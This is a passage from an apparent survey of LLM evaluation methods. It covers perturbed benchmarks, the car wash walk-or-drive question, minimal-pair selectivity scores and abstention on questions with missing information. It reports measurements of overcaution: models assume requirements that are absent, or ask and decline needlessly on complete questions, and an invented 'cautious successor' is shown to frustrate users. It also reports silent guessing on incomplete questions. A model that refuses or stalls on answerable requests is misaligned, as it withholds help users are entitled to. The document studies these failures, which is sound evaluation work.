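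These changes all keep the original answers, so they cannot rule out memorization. A frontier model that recovers the text of a 2024 problem may recognize it and recall the solution. The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are good evidence that these models do not depend on the usual layout of a question.

### Typos, extra spaces and paraphrases

Real users make spelling mistakes and phrase the same question in different ways. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made such changes to questions from eight existing benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. To check that the questions still had the same answers, they used a language model and, for the riskiest changes, three human experts. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the changed question kept all the information it needed.

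The table shows how much accuracy fell on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the drop under the most harmful change of its type, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Changes to words, such as typos | Added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
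| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The commercial models handled added spaces and punctuation far better than the open ones, but they were not much better with typos. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. The harm may have been small because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, probably in plainer and more standard language than many of the originals. Paraphrases by a wide range of people might have caused larger drops.

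These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical change because they use the most harmful one. If a model's score varies a little by chance, the lowest of several scores will usually be below the original even when none of the changes matters. The GPT-5 results also come from a setting with very little reasoning. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average drop only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points, but raised overall accuracy.

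Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This is a good reason not to read much into small differences on a leaderboard. The 63% figure does not measure how large the differences were, since two models with nearly equal scores can change places when only a few answers change.

They also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the total variance divides into two parts:

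total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

A model's results vary within items when it solves the same item in some wordings but not others, and between items when it solves some items more often than others. Within-item variance was about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

Wording can account for a large share of a model's variance even when the model is usually right. If a model solves every item in 90% of the wordings, it has no variance between items, so wording accounts for all of its variance. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so some of what they count as the effect of wording may be ordinary variation between attempts. They therefore describe their estimate as an upper limit.

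To judge whether a new model has improved, it's more useful to compare it with the old one on the same set of wordings. A gain that appears only with the benchmark's usual wording probably reflects familiarity with its format. If the gain is about the same with typos and paraphrases, familiarity with the format is a less likely explanation, although the model could still have memorized the answers.

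### When a small edit changes the method

MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark based on competition problems, includes edits that look minor but require a new solution. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of *x* + 4/*x* when *x* is positive. A standard inequality shows that the sum can't be less than 4, and it equals 4 when *x* is 2. Now suppose *x* has to be at least 3. The inequality still holds, but *x* can no longer be 2, so the smallest value is 3 + 4/3, or about 4.33.

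A model that answers 4 has probably applied a familiar method without checking that it still works. This kind of edit can catch a model that has learned the method but not when it applies, which new numbers alone might not do. However, the results are harder to interpret because the new question may also be more difficult. Golikov and colleagues make this objection to several earlier benchmarks, including MATH-Perturb, and designed their own changes to leave the mathematics unchanged.

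The wrong answers can help separate the two explanations. If most exactly match what the old method would give, the model is probably misapplying it. If they are scattered, the new problem may just be too difficult. Edits that reverse the right answer need the same care.

### What makes a perturbation a fair test

A fair perturbation has to be about as hard as the original, unless the evaluator wants to test something harder. New numbers should have as many digits as the old ones and require the same kinds of calculation. If the text is altered, the model needs enough room to decode the problem before it starts to solve it. The best check is to have people solve both versions, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. If people also do worse on the new version, a drop in a model's score is not clear evidence of a shortcut.

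Each question also needs one clear answer. A program can recalculate the answer for each version of a template, but it can't check whether the wording still makes sense, so several people should solve a sample of the questions without seeing the expected answer. This is especially important for questions with distractors, where the evaluator has to decide in advance what a sensible reader would ignore.

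Evaluators should treat all variants of a template as a group in their statistics, and should use many templates rather than many variants of a few. With a score of 80% and the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, 100 templates with 50 variants each give a standard error of about 2.9 points. Ten times as many variants per template would hardly reduce it. Spreading the same 5,000 questions over 1,000 templates would reduce the standard error to about 1 point. The models should also attempt the original questions several times, so that the comparison does not depend on one lucky or unlucky score.

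Evaluators should keep some templates private. Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates, so a developer can generate any number of variants and train on them.

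## Small edits that reverse the right answer

Changing a problem's numbers or adding irrelevant facts doesn't change how to solve it. An evaluator can also change a single fact so that the opposite answer becomes right. The original and edited versions then form a minimal pair. A model that gives the same answer to both versions will get one wrong. To get both right, it has to use the changed fact, guess correctly, or have learned both versions. The best-studied pairs are based on the car wash question.

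### The car wash question

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) traces the question to a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car and asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The post spread widely in February 2026, and the software company Opper put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 11 models correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, chose to drive every time, 15 did so on some attempts, and 33, including GPT-5.2, never did.

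More than half of the 11 models that passed at first were therefore unreliable. GPT-5 passed seven of its ten repeats. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at first, then passed four of its ten. Even ten correct answers out of ten leave some doubt, because a model that answers "drive" 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

Some correct answers were given for reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar model first recommended driving because producing the food to fuel a walk would supposedly pollute more than a 50-meter drive. In the ten repeats, it made much the same argument but recommended walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic car wash might require driving the car in, but still chose walking.

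Sonnet's answer suggests that a model can have the relevant knowledge without using it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap on 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The model GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the task in 44% of cases. Models could often supply the missing common sense when the researchers asked about it outside the task. The researchers selected tasks that a model had failed, so these figures don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use. If a model already knows that a car has to be at the car wash, it can pass the question later without learning anything new about cars.

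### What people's mistakes imply

Many people objected that humans would fail the question too. To find out, Opper had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question, with the same two choices, and 71.5% said to drive. In the ten-run test, seven of the 53 models did better than that.

The human figure is only loosely comparable to GPT-5's 70%, because it is a share of people who each answered once, while GPT-5's is a share of one model's attempts. Perhaps 28.5% of people would always choose to walk, or perhaps many of those who chose it pressed a button without thinking.

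Carelessness probably does not explain all such errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave short everyday scenes to 142 people and 46 models. In one scene, soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove. Nearly everyone correctly answered that the soup gets warmer. When the soup was on the table, the expected answer was that it gets colder, and people often got this wrong. People's average accuracy across all scenes was 71%. In a second group of 70 people, those who missed a question tended to miss it again when it came up later, and some defended their answers.

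Studdiford and Lupyan argue that both people and models reason about everyday events largely by matching patterns. If so, a failure after a one-word edit does not show that models lack an ability that people have. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the car wash question alone that models can't reason. But some of the expected answers are debatable. For example, a reader may assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the soup. People and models can also make similar errors for different reasons, and the evidence about causes comes only from the models, in which the researchers could alter the activity of individual neurons.

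Walking to the car wash is still bad advice, even though some people choose it too. The human failure rate mainly shows that a single question is a poor measure of general reasoning. GPT-5.2 failed the car wash question ten times out of ten but scored 87% on Studdiford and Lupyan's scenes, well above the average person.

### Why "drive" is ambiguous evidence

We learn little from even a correct answer without a second version of the question. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 trick questions, each scored separately. Five involve something that has to be physically present. One of these asks whether to walk or sail to a dock where the user's boat needs repairs. Eight models averaged only 40% on these five questions. Tang says any child could answer them but did not test any people, and more than a quarter of adults missed the very similar car wash question.

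GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o on BrainBench overall. But we can't tell how much of any gain on questions like the one about the boat comes from better reasoning, because a model that always recommends taking the vehicle would get them all right.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations with a second question, in which the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. The car no longer has to be there, so the user should walk. A model that bases its answer on whether the car is needed will change its answer, but one that always recommends driving will not.

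Let *p*_A be the probability that a model chooses to drive when the car has to be there, and *p*_R the probability that it chooses to drive when this requirement has been removed. Selectivity is the difference between them:

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

A perfectly selective model scores 1, and any model that ignores the requirement scores 0. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy on the two versions, puts the same information on a more familiar scale:

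balanced accuracy = ½(*p*_A + 1 − *p*_R) = (1 + *S*) / 2

Li and colleagues applied these measures to 100 pairs of everyday questions, using the same definitions for whichever action the hidden requirement calls for. Claude Opus 4.6 had a *p*_A of 1.00 and a *p*_R of 0.18, for a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. GPT-5.4 had a *p*_A of 0.92 and a *p*_R of 0.31, for a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.81. A model that always chose to drive would have a value of 1 for both probabilities, so its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 0.5, the same as random guessing. It would still score 100% on questions like the original one, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

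We can also work out how much ordinary scoring flatters a model:

*p*_A − balanced accuracy = ½(*p*_R − (1 − *p*_A))

The first term in the brackets is how often the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and the second is how often it misses a requirement that is there. For GPT-5.4 these rates are 0.31 and 0.08, so ordinary scoring overstates its performance by about 0.11. If a model made both mistakes equally often, its ordinary score would equal its balanced accuracy.

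### How distance affects the answer

Before building their 100 pairs, Li and colleagues studied seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly. They measured each model's preference as

*s* = log(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

Positive values indicate a preference for walking. The distance to the car wash ranged from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. The same range applied to a question about going out for coffee, where distance is a sensible basis for the decision. A model that based its answer on needing the car at the car wash should prefer driving there at any distance.

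At 100 meters, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car wash question. Their preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for coffee. The need for the car weakened this preference, but not enough to reverse it at 100 meters, and these models switched to driving only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

GPT-OSS-120B correctly preferred to drive to the car wash at every distance, even though it responded less to the need for the car than Qwen3-14B, which got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking to begin with. For coffee 10 meters away, *s* was 0.9, which makes walking about 2.5 times as likely as driving, and for the car wash it fell by 3 to −2.1. Qwen3-14B's *s* fell by 6, twice as much, but it started at 17.8, so the model still preferred to walk.

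Li and colleagues conclude that the need for the car shifts these models' decisions by a roughly constant amount but does not determine them. For Qwen3-8B, however, the shift averaged 4.9 and was 8.8 at 10 meters, where the short distance most favored walking. The correlations between the curves were all at least 0.80, but correlation compares only the curves' shapes and can be high even if one curve is much flatter than the other.

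The measurement also leaves out any reasoning a model would write before its answer. GPT-OSS-120B consistently preferred driving here. In Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give a reason, it chose driving in only one of ten runs. The curves describe a model's immediate preference, which may differ from the advice it gives a user.

### From 500 prompts to 100 minimal pairs

To see how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday decisions. In 142 of them, an unstated requirement, such as the store being open or the shop offering the service, rules out the tempting option. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on these prompts but only 61.5% when something had to be physically present, as in the car wash question. For the other kinds of requirement, they averaged between 82% and 93%.

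The models averaged 73.9% on 141 prompts rewritten to remove the requirement, which suggests that some of them favored the cautious option even when it wasn't needed. But the rewritten prompts differed from the originals by about ten words on average, so other changes to the text could have affected the answers. The gift card version, for instance, also mentions a friend's birthday.

For CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs, the researchers made much smaller edits. In one pair they changed "couch" to "lamp", so the object was no longer too heavy to carry. The two versions of a question differ in length by at most two words. Five people rated each version, and none saw both versions of the same question in one round. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action for each version and two other people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed.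 They also set minimum scores for the raters' confidence and for how natural the text sounded.

Of 141 candidates, 100 were included in the test. The car wash scenario from the 500 prompts was among those rejected, even after a rewrite. The raters may have disagreed about the answer, or the edited version may have sounded unnatural. Disagreement would not be surprising, because if 71.5% of people choose to drive, the chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people do so is only about 56%.

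Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. The table shows seven of them and the human raters.

| | *p*_A | *p*_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
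| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models applied requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on *p*_A but fourth on selectivity. The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for selectivity overlap, at 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude and 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.4's interval, 0.52 to 0.70, is below both.

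The models' mistakes were also consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious action in both versions of 19 pairs, and there was no pair in which it usually chose the tempting action in both. Llama 4 Scout usually chose the cautious action in both versions of 39 pairs and the tempting action in both versions of 19.

Questions about physical presence remained the hardest. The ten models' average *p*_A on the 16 pairs of this type was 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 on every other type. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. This is a fair description of GPT-5.4, which got 47% on the 16 questions where presence mattered. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of these correctly every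 time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96%. The test also took place two months before GPT-6 Astra passed the human average on SimpleBench.

Selectivity weights both kinds of mistake equally, although their consequences differ. Someone who drives 50 meters to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed. An overcautious model may therefore be more useful than its selectivity suggests. Equal weighting still makes sense for evaluating reasoning, because a model that gives the same advice in both cases has not accounted for the fact that should change its answer.

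### Prompts that look like fixes

An added instruction can make a model more cautious everywhere, which would raise its score on the original questions without making it any more selective. Paired questions reveal this, because the change in selectivity is

Δ*S* = Δ*p*_A − Δ*p*_R

Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions necessary for the user's goal before answering. On CORE-100, its *p*_A barely moved, but its *p*_R rose by about 0.05, so its selectivity fell. When they instead told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious action far more often where it was unnecessary. Its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its *p*_A stayed almost the same.

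The researchers planned 12 comparisons, using three other instructions on four models. Only one showed a statistically significant improvement, a gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when told to break the goal into steps.

The instruction to list conditions had looked much better on the 500 prompts. GPT-5.4 answered 74.8% of them correctly in all ten tries, up from 65.8%, and Llama 4 Scout answered 57.8%, up from 51.2%. Llama's improvement came from the prompts without a hidden requirement. On the prompts that had one, the share it answered correctly every time fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, so the instruction made it worse at the task the researchers wanted to improve.

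GPT-5.4, however, improved by more than 10 points on both kinds of prompt, which a general shift toward caution can't explain. The difference between the two tests may have more to do with answer format. CORE-100 requires the model to put its choice on the first line, so a model that does no private reasoning has to choose before it can list any conditions. On the 500 prompts, models could answer freely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that format is one of several differences between the tests but did not examine its effect separately.

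Jo's two studies of the car wash question also suggest that the order matters. In the first, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several prompts, with the distance set at 100 meters. Without any instructions, it never recommended driving. When a short prompt told it to write down the situation, task, action and result, the STAR method from job interviews, it recommended driving 17 times. When Jo supplied details about the user without STAR, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it answered correctly only six times.

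The model's task descriptions suggest why STAR helped. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it described the task in terms of the person.

The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model recommended driving in 100 out of 100 attempts. Jo then placed the same STAR steps inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program. The model recommended driving in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

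Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. In one manual test, the model first recommended walking, then went through the STAR steps and ended by telling the user to drive. This explanation is plausible, but the two prompts also differ in length and in the role they give the model. Moving or removing these instructions would test it more directly.

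It is also unclear how much STAR helped Sonnet 4.6, the newer model, because Jo did not ask it the question without STAR. Neither study included a version in which the user should walk, so the results don't show whether STAR helped the model notice the car or made driving a more likely answer to any question of this kind.

### Retests of a famous question

As the question became better known, developers could have trained on it, deliberately or not. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky said the question no longer works because it has been on Reddit and models have learned it. She offered no test results, and other people's results do not support so broad a claim. Horrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* reports 21 wrong answers in 51 runs on consumer chatbots in May 2026.

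Horrocks also found that whether extended thinking was on could matter more than which model was used. Without it, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With it, all except GPT-5.4 passed.

DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, and Horrocks attributes the change to an update. Mistral's new default model did worse than the one it replaced. These comparisons are weak evidence of a lasting change because *The Carwash Test* counts only the first response in a new chat, according to its method page. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in the Opper test show that a model can easily fail once and pass the next time. Horrocks doesn't claim to know why R1 improved, but asking it about the gift card would have helped explain it. If R1 also recommended driving there, it had probably learned an answer to walk-or-drive questions.

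### Earlier tests with reversed answers

Researchers used small edits of this kind well before the car wash question. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed testing a model on a contrast set, which is a group of close variations of the same item with their right answers. A model counts as consistent on the set only if it answers every variation correctly. An always-drive model has a selectivity of 0 and would fail this test on every minimal pair. A model that guesses at random would also have a selectivity of 0, but it would get both versions right in about a quarter of the pairs, so consistency scores need to be compared with the score expected from guessing.

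A similar dispute arose in 2023 over theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. Michal Kosinski had reported that language models could solve classic tests of it about as well as nine-year-olds. In a typical test story, a container is mislabeled, and a person who has read only the label should have a false belief about what is inside. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details of the stories and found that models failed. In one altered story, the container is transparent, so the person can see what it holds and should not be mistaken.

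A model that still predicts a false belief may be repeating the usual ending, or it may have missed something simpler. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) edited the story about the transparent container step by step to find out which inference the models failed to make. Their results suggest that models often did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize its contents. This is a failure of common sense, but it does not show that the models could not reason about beliefs. One altered story could not have separated these explanations. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the original stories were probably in GPT-4's training data, so its good results on them may also reflect memory.

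### Forced choices and human ratings

CORE-100 makes models choose between two actions, which is easy to score but unlike most conversations. In a chat, the same question might get a longer answer that covers both cases. But someone has to grade free answers, and the grader can make mistakes. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the CORE-100 answers, and gave it a description of the hidden requirement even for the versions without one. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the right answer and the model's response, its grades matched the actual choices in all 480 cases.

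The human score of 0.87 also needs caution because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions. Suppose that people choose the expected action 80% of the time in both versions of every question. Their true selectivity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If we keep only the questions on which at least four of five raters happened to choose the expected action, average agreement will be about 89%, and selectivity will appear to be 0.78. The effect in CORE-100 may be smaller, but it also raises the human score, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their finding that nine of the ten models were less selective than people is therefore uncertain for the models that came close, such as DeepSeek R1 with 0.84. A fair comparison would require a new group of people to answer the final 100 pairs.

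## Questions with necessary information left out

People leave facts out of almost every question they ask. The car wash question doesn't mention that the car has to be there, but anyone who knows what a car wash is can fill that in. Other omissions leave several possible answers, and common sense isn't enough to tell which is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example. A vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give her. The answer is 50 mg for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 mg for a 30-kilogram dog, but the owner hasn't given the weight. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives a mathematical example. Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many are left. The answer is *x* − 1, where *x* is the number she started with, but the user hasn't given *x*.

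A missing-information question omits a fact needed to answer it properly. A model can respond to the dog owner by asking for the weight, declining to name a dose, or assuming a weight and stating the assumption. It can also give a conditional answer, 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, which may be the most useful reply. The worrying response is a silent guess, where the model names a dose without mentioning that the weight is missing. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how AI agents behave on everyday tasks, also includes mixed responses, such as starting the work while asking for the missing fact.

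### Choosing the right question

Li, Kim and Wang built their benchmark from problems that originally had all the necessary information. For the mathematics part, annotators solved grade-school problems and translated them into variables and equations. The researchers discarded problems that the annotators found ambiguous, then withheld one value needed for the answer from each remaining problem. The model had to choose a clarifying question from a list. A question was correct if it asked for a value that the user had not already supplied, directly or indirectly, and that would be enough to solve the problem. In Janet's case, the right question is how many eggs she had at first. Asking how many she ate is wrong because the user has already given that number.

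The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person named Alice (for example, if she is jittery and strange, she is stubborn), and the model chooses which of her traits to ask about. In the planning problems, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked. The table shows results for four models from 2024 and early 2025, tested without worked examples in the prompt.

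| Model | Math, as equations | Math, in words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98.0% | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96.7% | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.7% | 91.3% | 30.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |

We can't compare the subjects directly, because the logic and planning problems had much longer lists of choices, averaging about 38 and 46 respectively. But inability to do the logic doesn't explain the low logic scores, because each model's score hardly changed when the researchers kept only the problems it could solve with the missing fact restored. Planning scores rose, though Gemini's reached only 53.8%. A model can therefore become better at solving complete problems without becoming equally good at finding what is missing from incomplete ones.

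Every mathematics problem in the first test lacked something, and the list of questions hinted at what it might be, so the high scores are less impressive than they look. In a separate test, Li, Kim and Wang mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to solve the complete ones and answer "not sure" to the rest. They scored the "not sure" answers with F1, which combines the share of incomplete problems a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. Gemini scored 37 on the word problems, below the 50 expected from flagging half the problems at random, although it had chosen the right question 84.7% of the time in the first test. On planning, where about 42% of the problems were incomplete, GPT-4o answered "not sure" only 0.7% of the time.

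### Long reasoning about unsolvable problems

Early reasoning models often did worse at this than models that answered directly. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked by hand that each had become unsolvable. In one original problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and nobody can calculate his weekly distance without all three numbers. The table shows the average length of five models' responses in tokens and how often the models abstained, meaning that they identified the missing fact and either declined to answer or asked for it.

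| Model | Abstained, incomplete | Abstained, complete | Length, incomplete | Length, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 0.5% | 219 | 246 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions | 24.6% | 0.2% | 2,302 | 519 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |

The reasoning models wrote much more when a number was missing, and most of them still gave an answer. When asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek R1 reasoned for thousands of tokens and answered 2. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack genuine critical thinking. That conclusion doesn't fit o1 well, since it abstained more often than GPT-4o. The reasoning models also often noticed early on that a number was missing, but didn't act on it and kept going.

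Comparing models from different developers can't show whether reasoning training caused the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models more directly, with the ordinary models they came from. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions may lack context, have unclear intent, rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary ones. They did worse even on mathematics and science, which their training had emphasized.

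The researchers also varied how long one of the reasoning models, s1.1, could think. With more time, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but its rate of abstention stayed the same or fell. They suggest that the training rewards may be the cause. If a model earns one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Their results for Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training, support this explanation, since abstention got worse after the stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded checkable answers.

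A prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of models abstain more often, without many more needless refusals. So a higher abstention rate could come from either a better model or a new instruction in the product. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning during training also increased abstention, which fits what Fan and colleagues found about long responses.

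The weakness remained in May 2026. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models solved most of the complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the incomplete ones. Again, models sometimes recognized that a fact was missing but still gave a definite answer.

### Why each incomplete question needs a complete twin

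A model that always asks for more information would get a perfect score on a test made up only of incomplete questions, even if it replied to "What is 2 + 3?" by asking what the 3 refers to. To detect this, evaluators also need a version of each question that includes the missing fact.

There are then two kinds of error. Let *m* be the share of incomplete questions that the model answers with a silent guess, and *f* the share of complete questions on which it needlessly asks or declines. In these terms, balanced accuracy is

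1 − (*m* + *f*) / 2

Suppose an old model rarely asks for anything, and its developer releases one of two possible successors. The table uses invented error rates.

| Model | *m* | *f* | Score on incomplete questions only | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 2% | 40% | 69% |
| Cautious successor | 10% | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Selective successor | 15% | 5% | 85% | 90% |
| Model that always asks | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

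On the incomplete questions alone, the cautious successor seems to have improved by 50 points and to be slightly better than the selective one. With the twins included, it has improved by only one point, because it asks more often but is hardly better at telling when it needs to.

Most questions in practice are complete enough to answer, so the two errors also occur at different rates. If one question in ten is incomplete, the old model will guess silently on 60 out of 1,000 questions and ask needlessly on 18. The cautious successor will guess silently on 10 but ask needlessly on 450, and most users would soon stop using it.

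The models that Fan and colleagues tested almost never abstained needlessly, so nearly all their errors were silent guesses. When scored only on whether they abstained when they should, o1 had a balanced accuracy of about 78% and DeepSeek R1 about 58%. Needless questions become a bigger concern once developers train models to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents one such training method, reports that its model asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and complete. Its comparison with other methods also found that two methods can ask about vague instructions at similar rates but differ substantially in how well they judge when to ask.

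The twin also shows whether the model can solve the problem when nothing is missing. If it fails the complete version too, "I don't know" may mean only that the problem was too hard. The two versions should differ as little as possible, because a large omission is easier to spot. For their mathematics questions, Kirichenko and colleagues removed everything before the final question, which would reduce the problem about James to how many meters he runs in a week. Fan and colleagues removed only one number, so their models had to work out that the remaining facts were not enough.

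### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, the missing facts often come later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will say three hours and have to change its answer.

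The tasks also included programming, database queries, and summaries of long documents. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over a conversation than when they came all at once. The splitting itself did little harm, since models given all the pieces together in a list scored 95% as well as with the original instructions. The models did worse in conversation even though they often had several chances to answer, with the simulation ending as soon as they got one right.

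Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to separate lost ability from lost consistency. They defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores
unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The paper concludes that the models mostly lost consistency. They tended to propose complete solutions too early, make assumptions about details the user had not yet given, and then rely on their own earlier answers.

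This division makes the loss of ability look small partly because four of the six tasks were scored as pass or fail. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only three when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its average falls by 70 points, but its aptitude doesn't change because its 90th percentile is 100 both times. The small drop in aptitude means that the models could usually still solve the problem on a good run. A user who has the conversation once would still notice a large decline.

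Repeating the facts helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% when it received the full instructions at once and 59.1% when it received them in pieces. When the simulated user restated everything at the end, it averaged 76.6%. Its earlier mistakes apparently still affected its answers, since the last message contained all the information.

The conversations were simulated, and real users may supply more facts at a time or correct a bad assumption. But two models tested with fewer, larger pieces also became less reliable, even when the instruction was split into only two. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model, and reports that a method for clarifying what the user wants reduced it significantly. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec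 (2026) trained small models to respond to the pieces as they would to the full instruction, and the models reached 92% to 100% of the full-instruction score. The models learned from their own answers, so they probably gained little new knowledge of mathematics or programming. The training was a targeted fix for one way of conversing, but it was useful because it helped with many kinds of tasks.

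### Agents with incomplete instructions

An agent that guesses wrongly about a missing requirement can spend hours building the wrong thing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much agents gain by asking first. Its 100 software projects were based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions before it started programming, but got no answers after that. A project counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

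For two of the models, the researchers compared this procedure with one in which the agent couldn't ask questions and one in which it received all the requirements at the start.

| Model | No questions | With questions | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The share of the loss that questions recovered is

(score with questions − score without) / (score with all requirements − score without)

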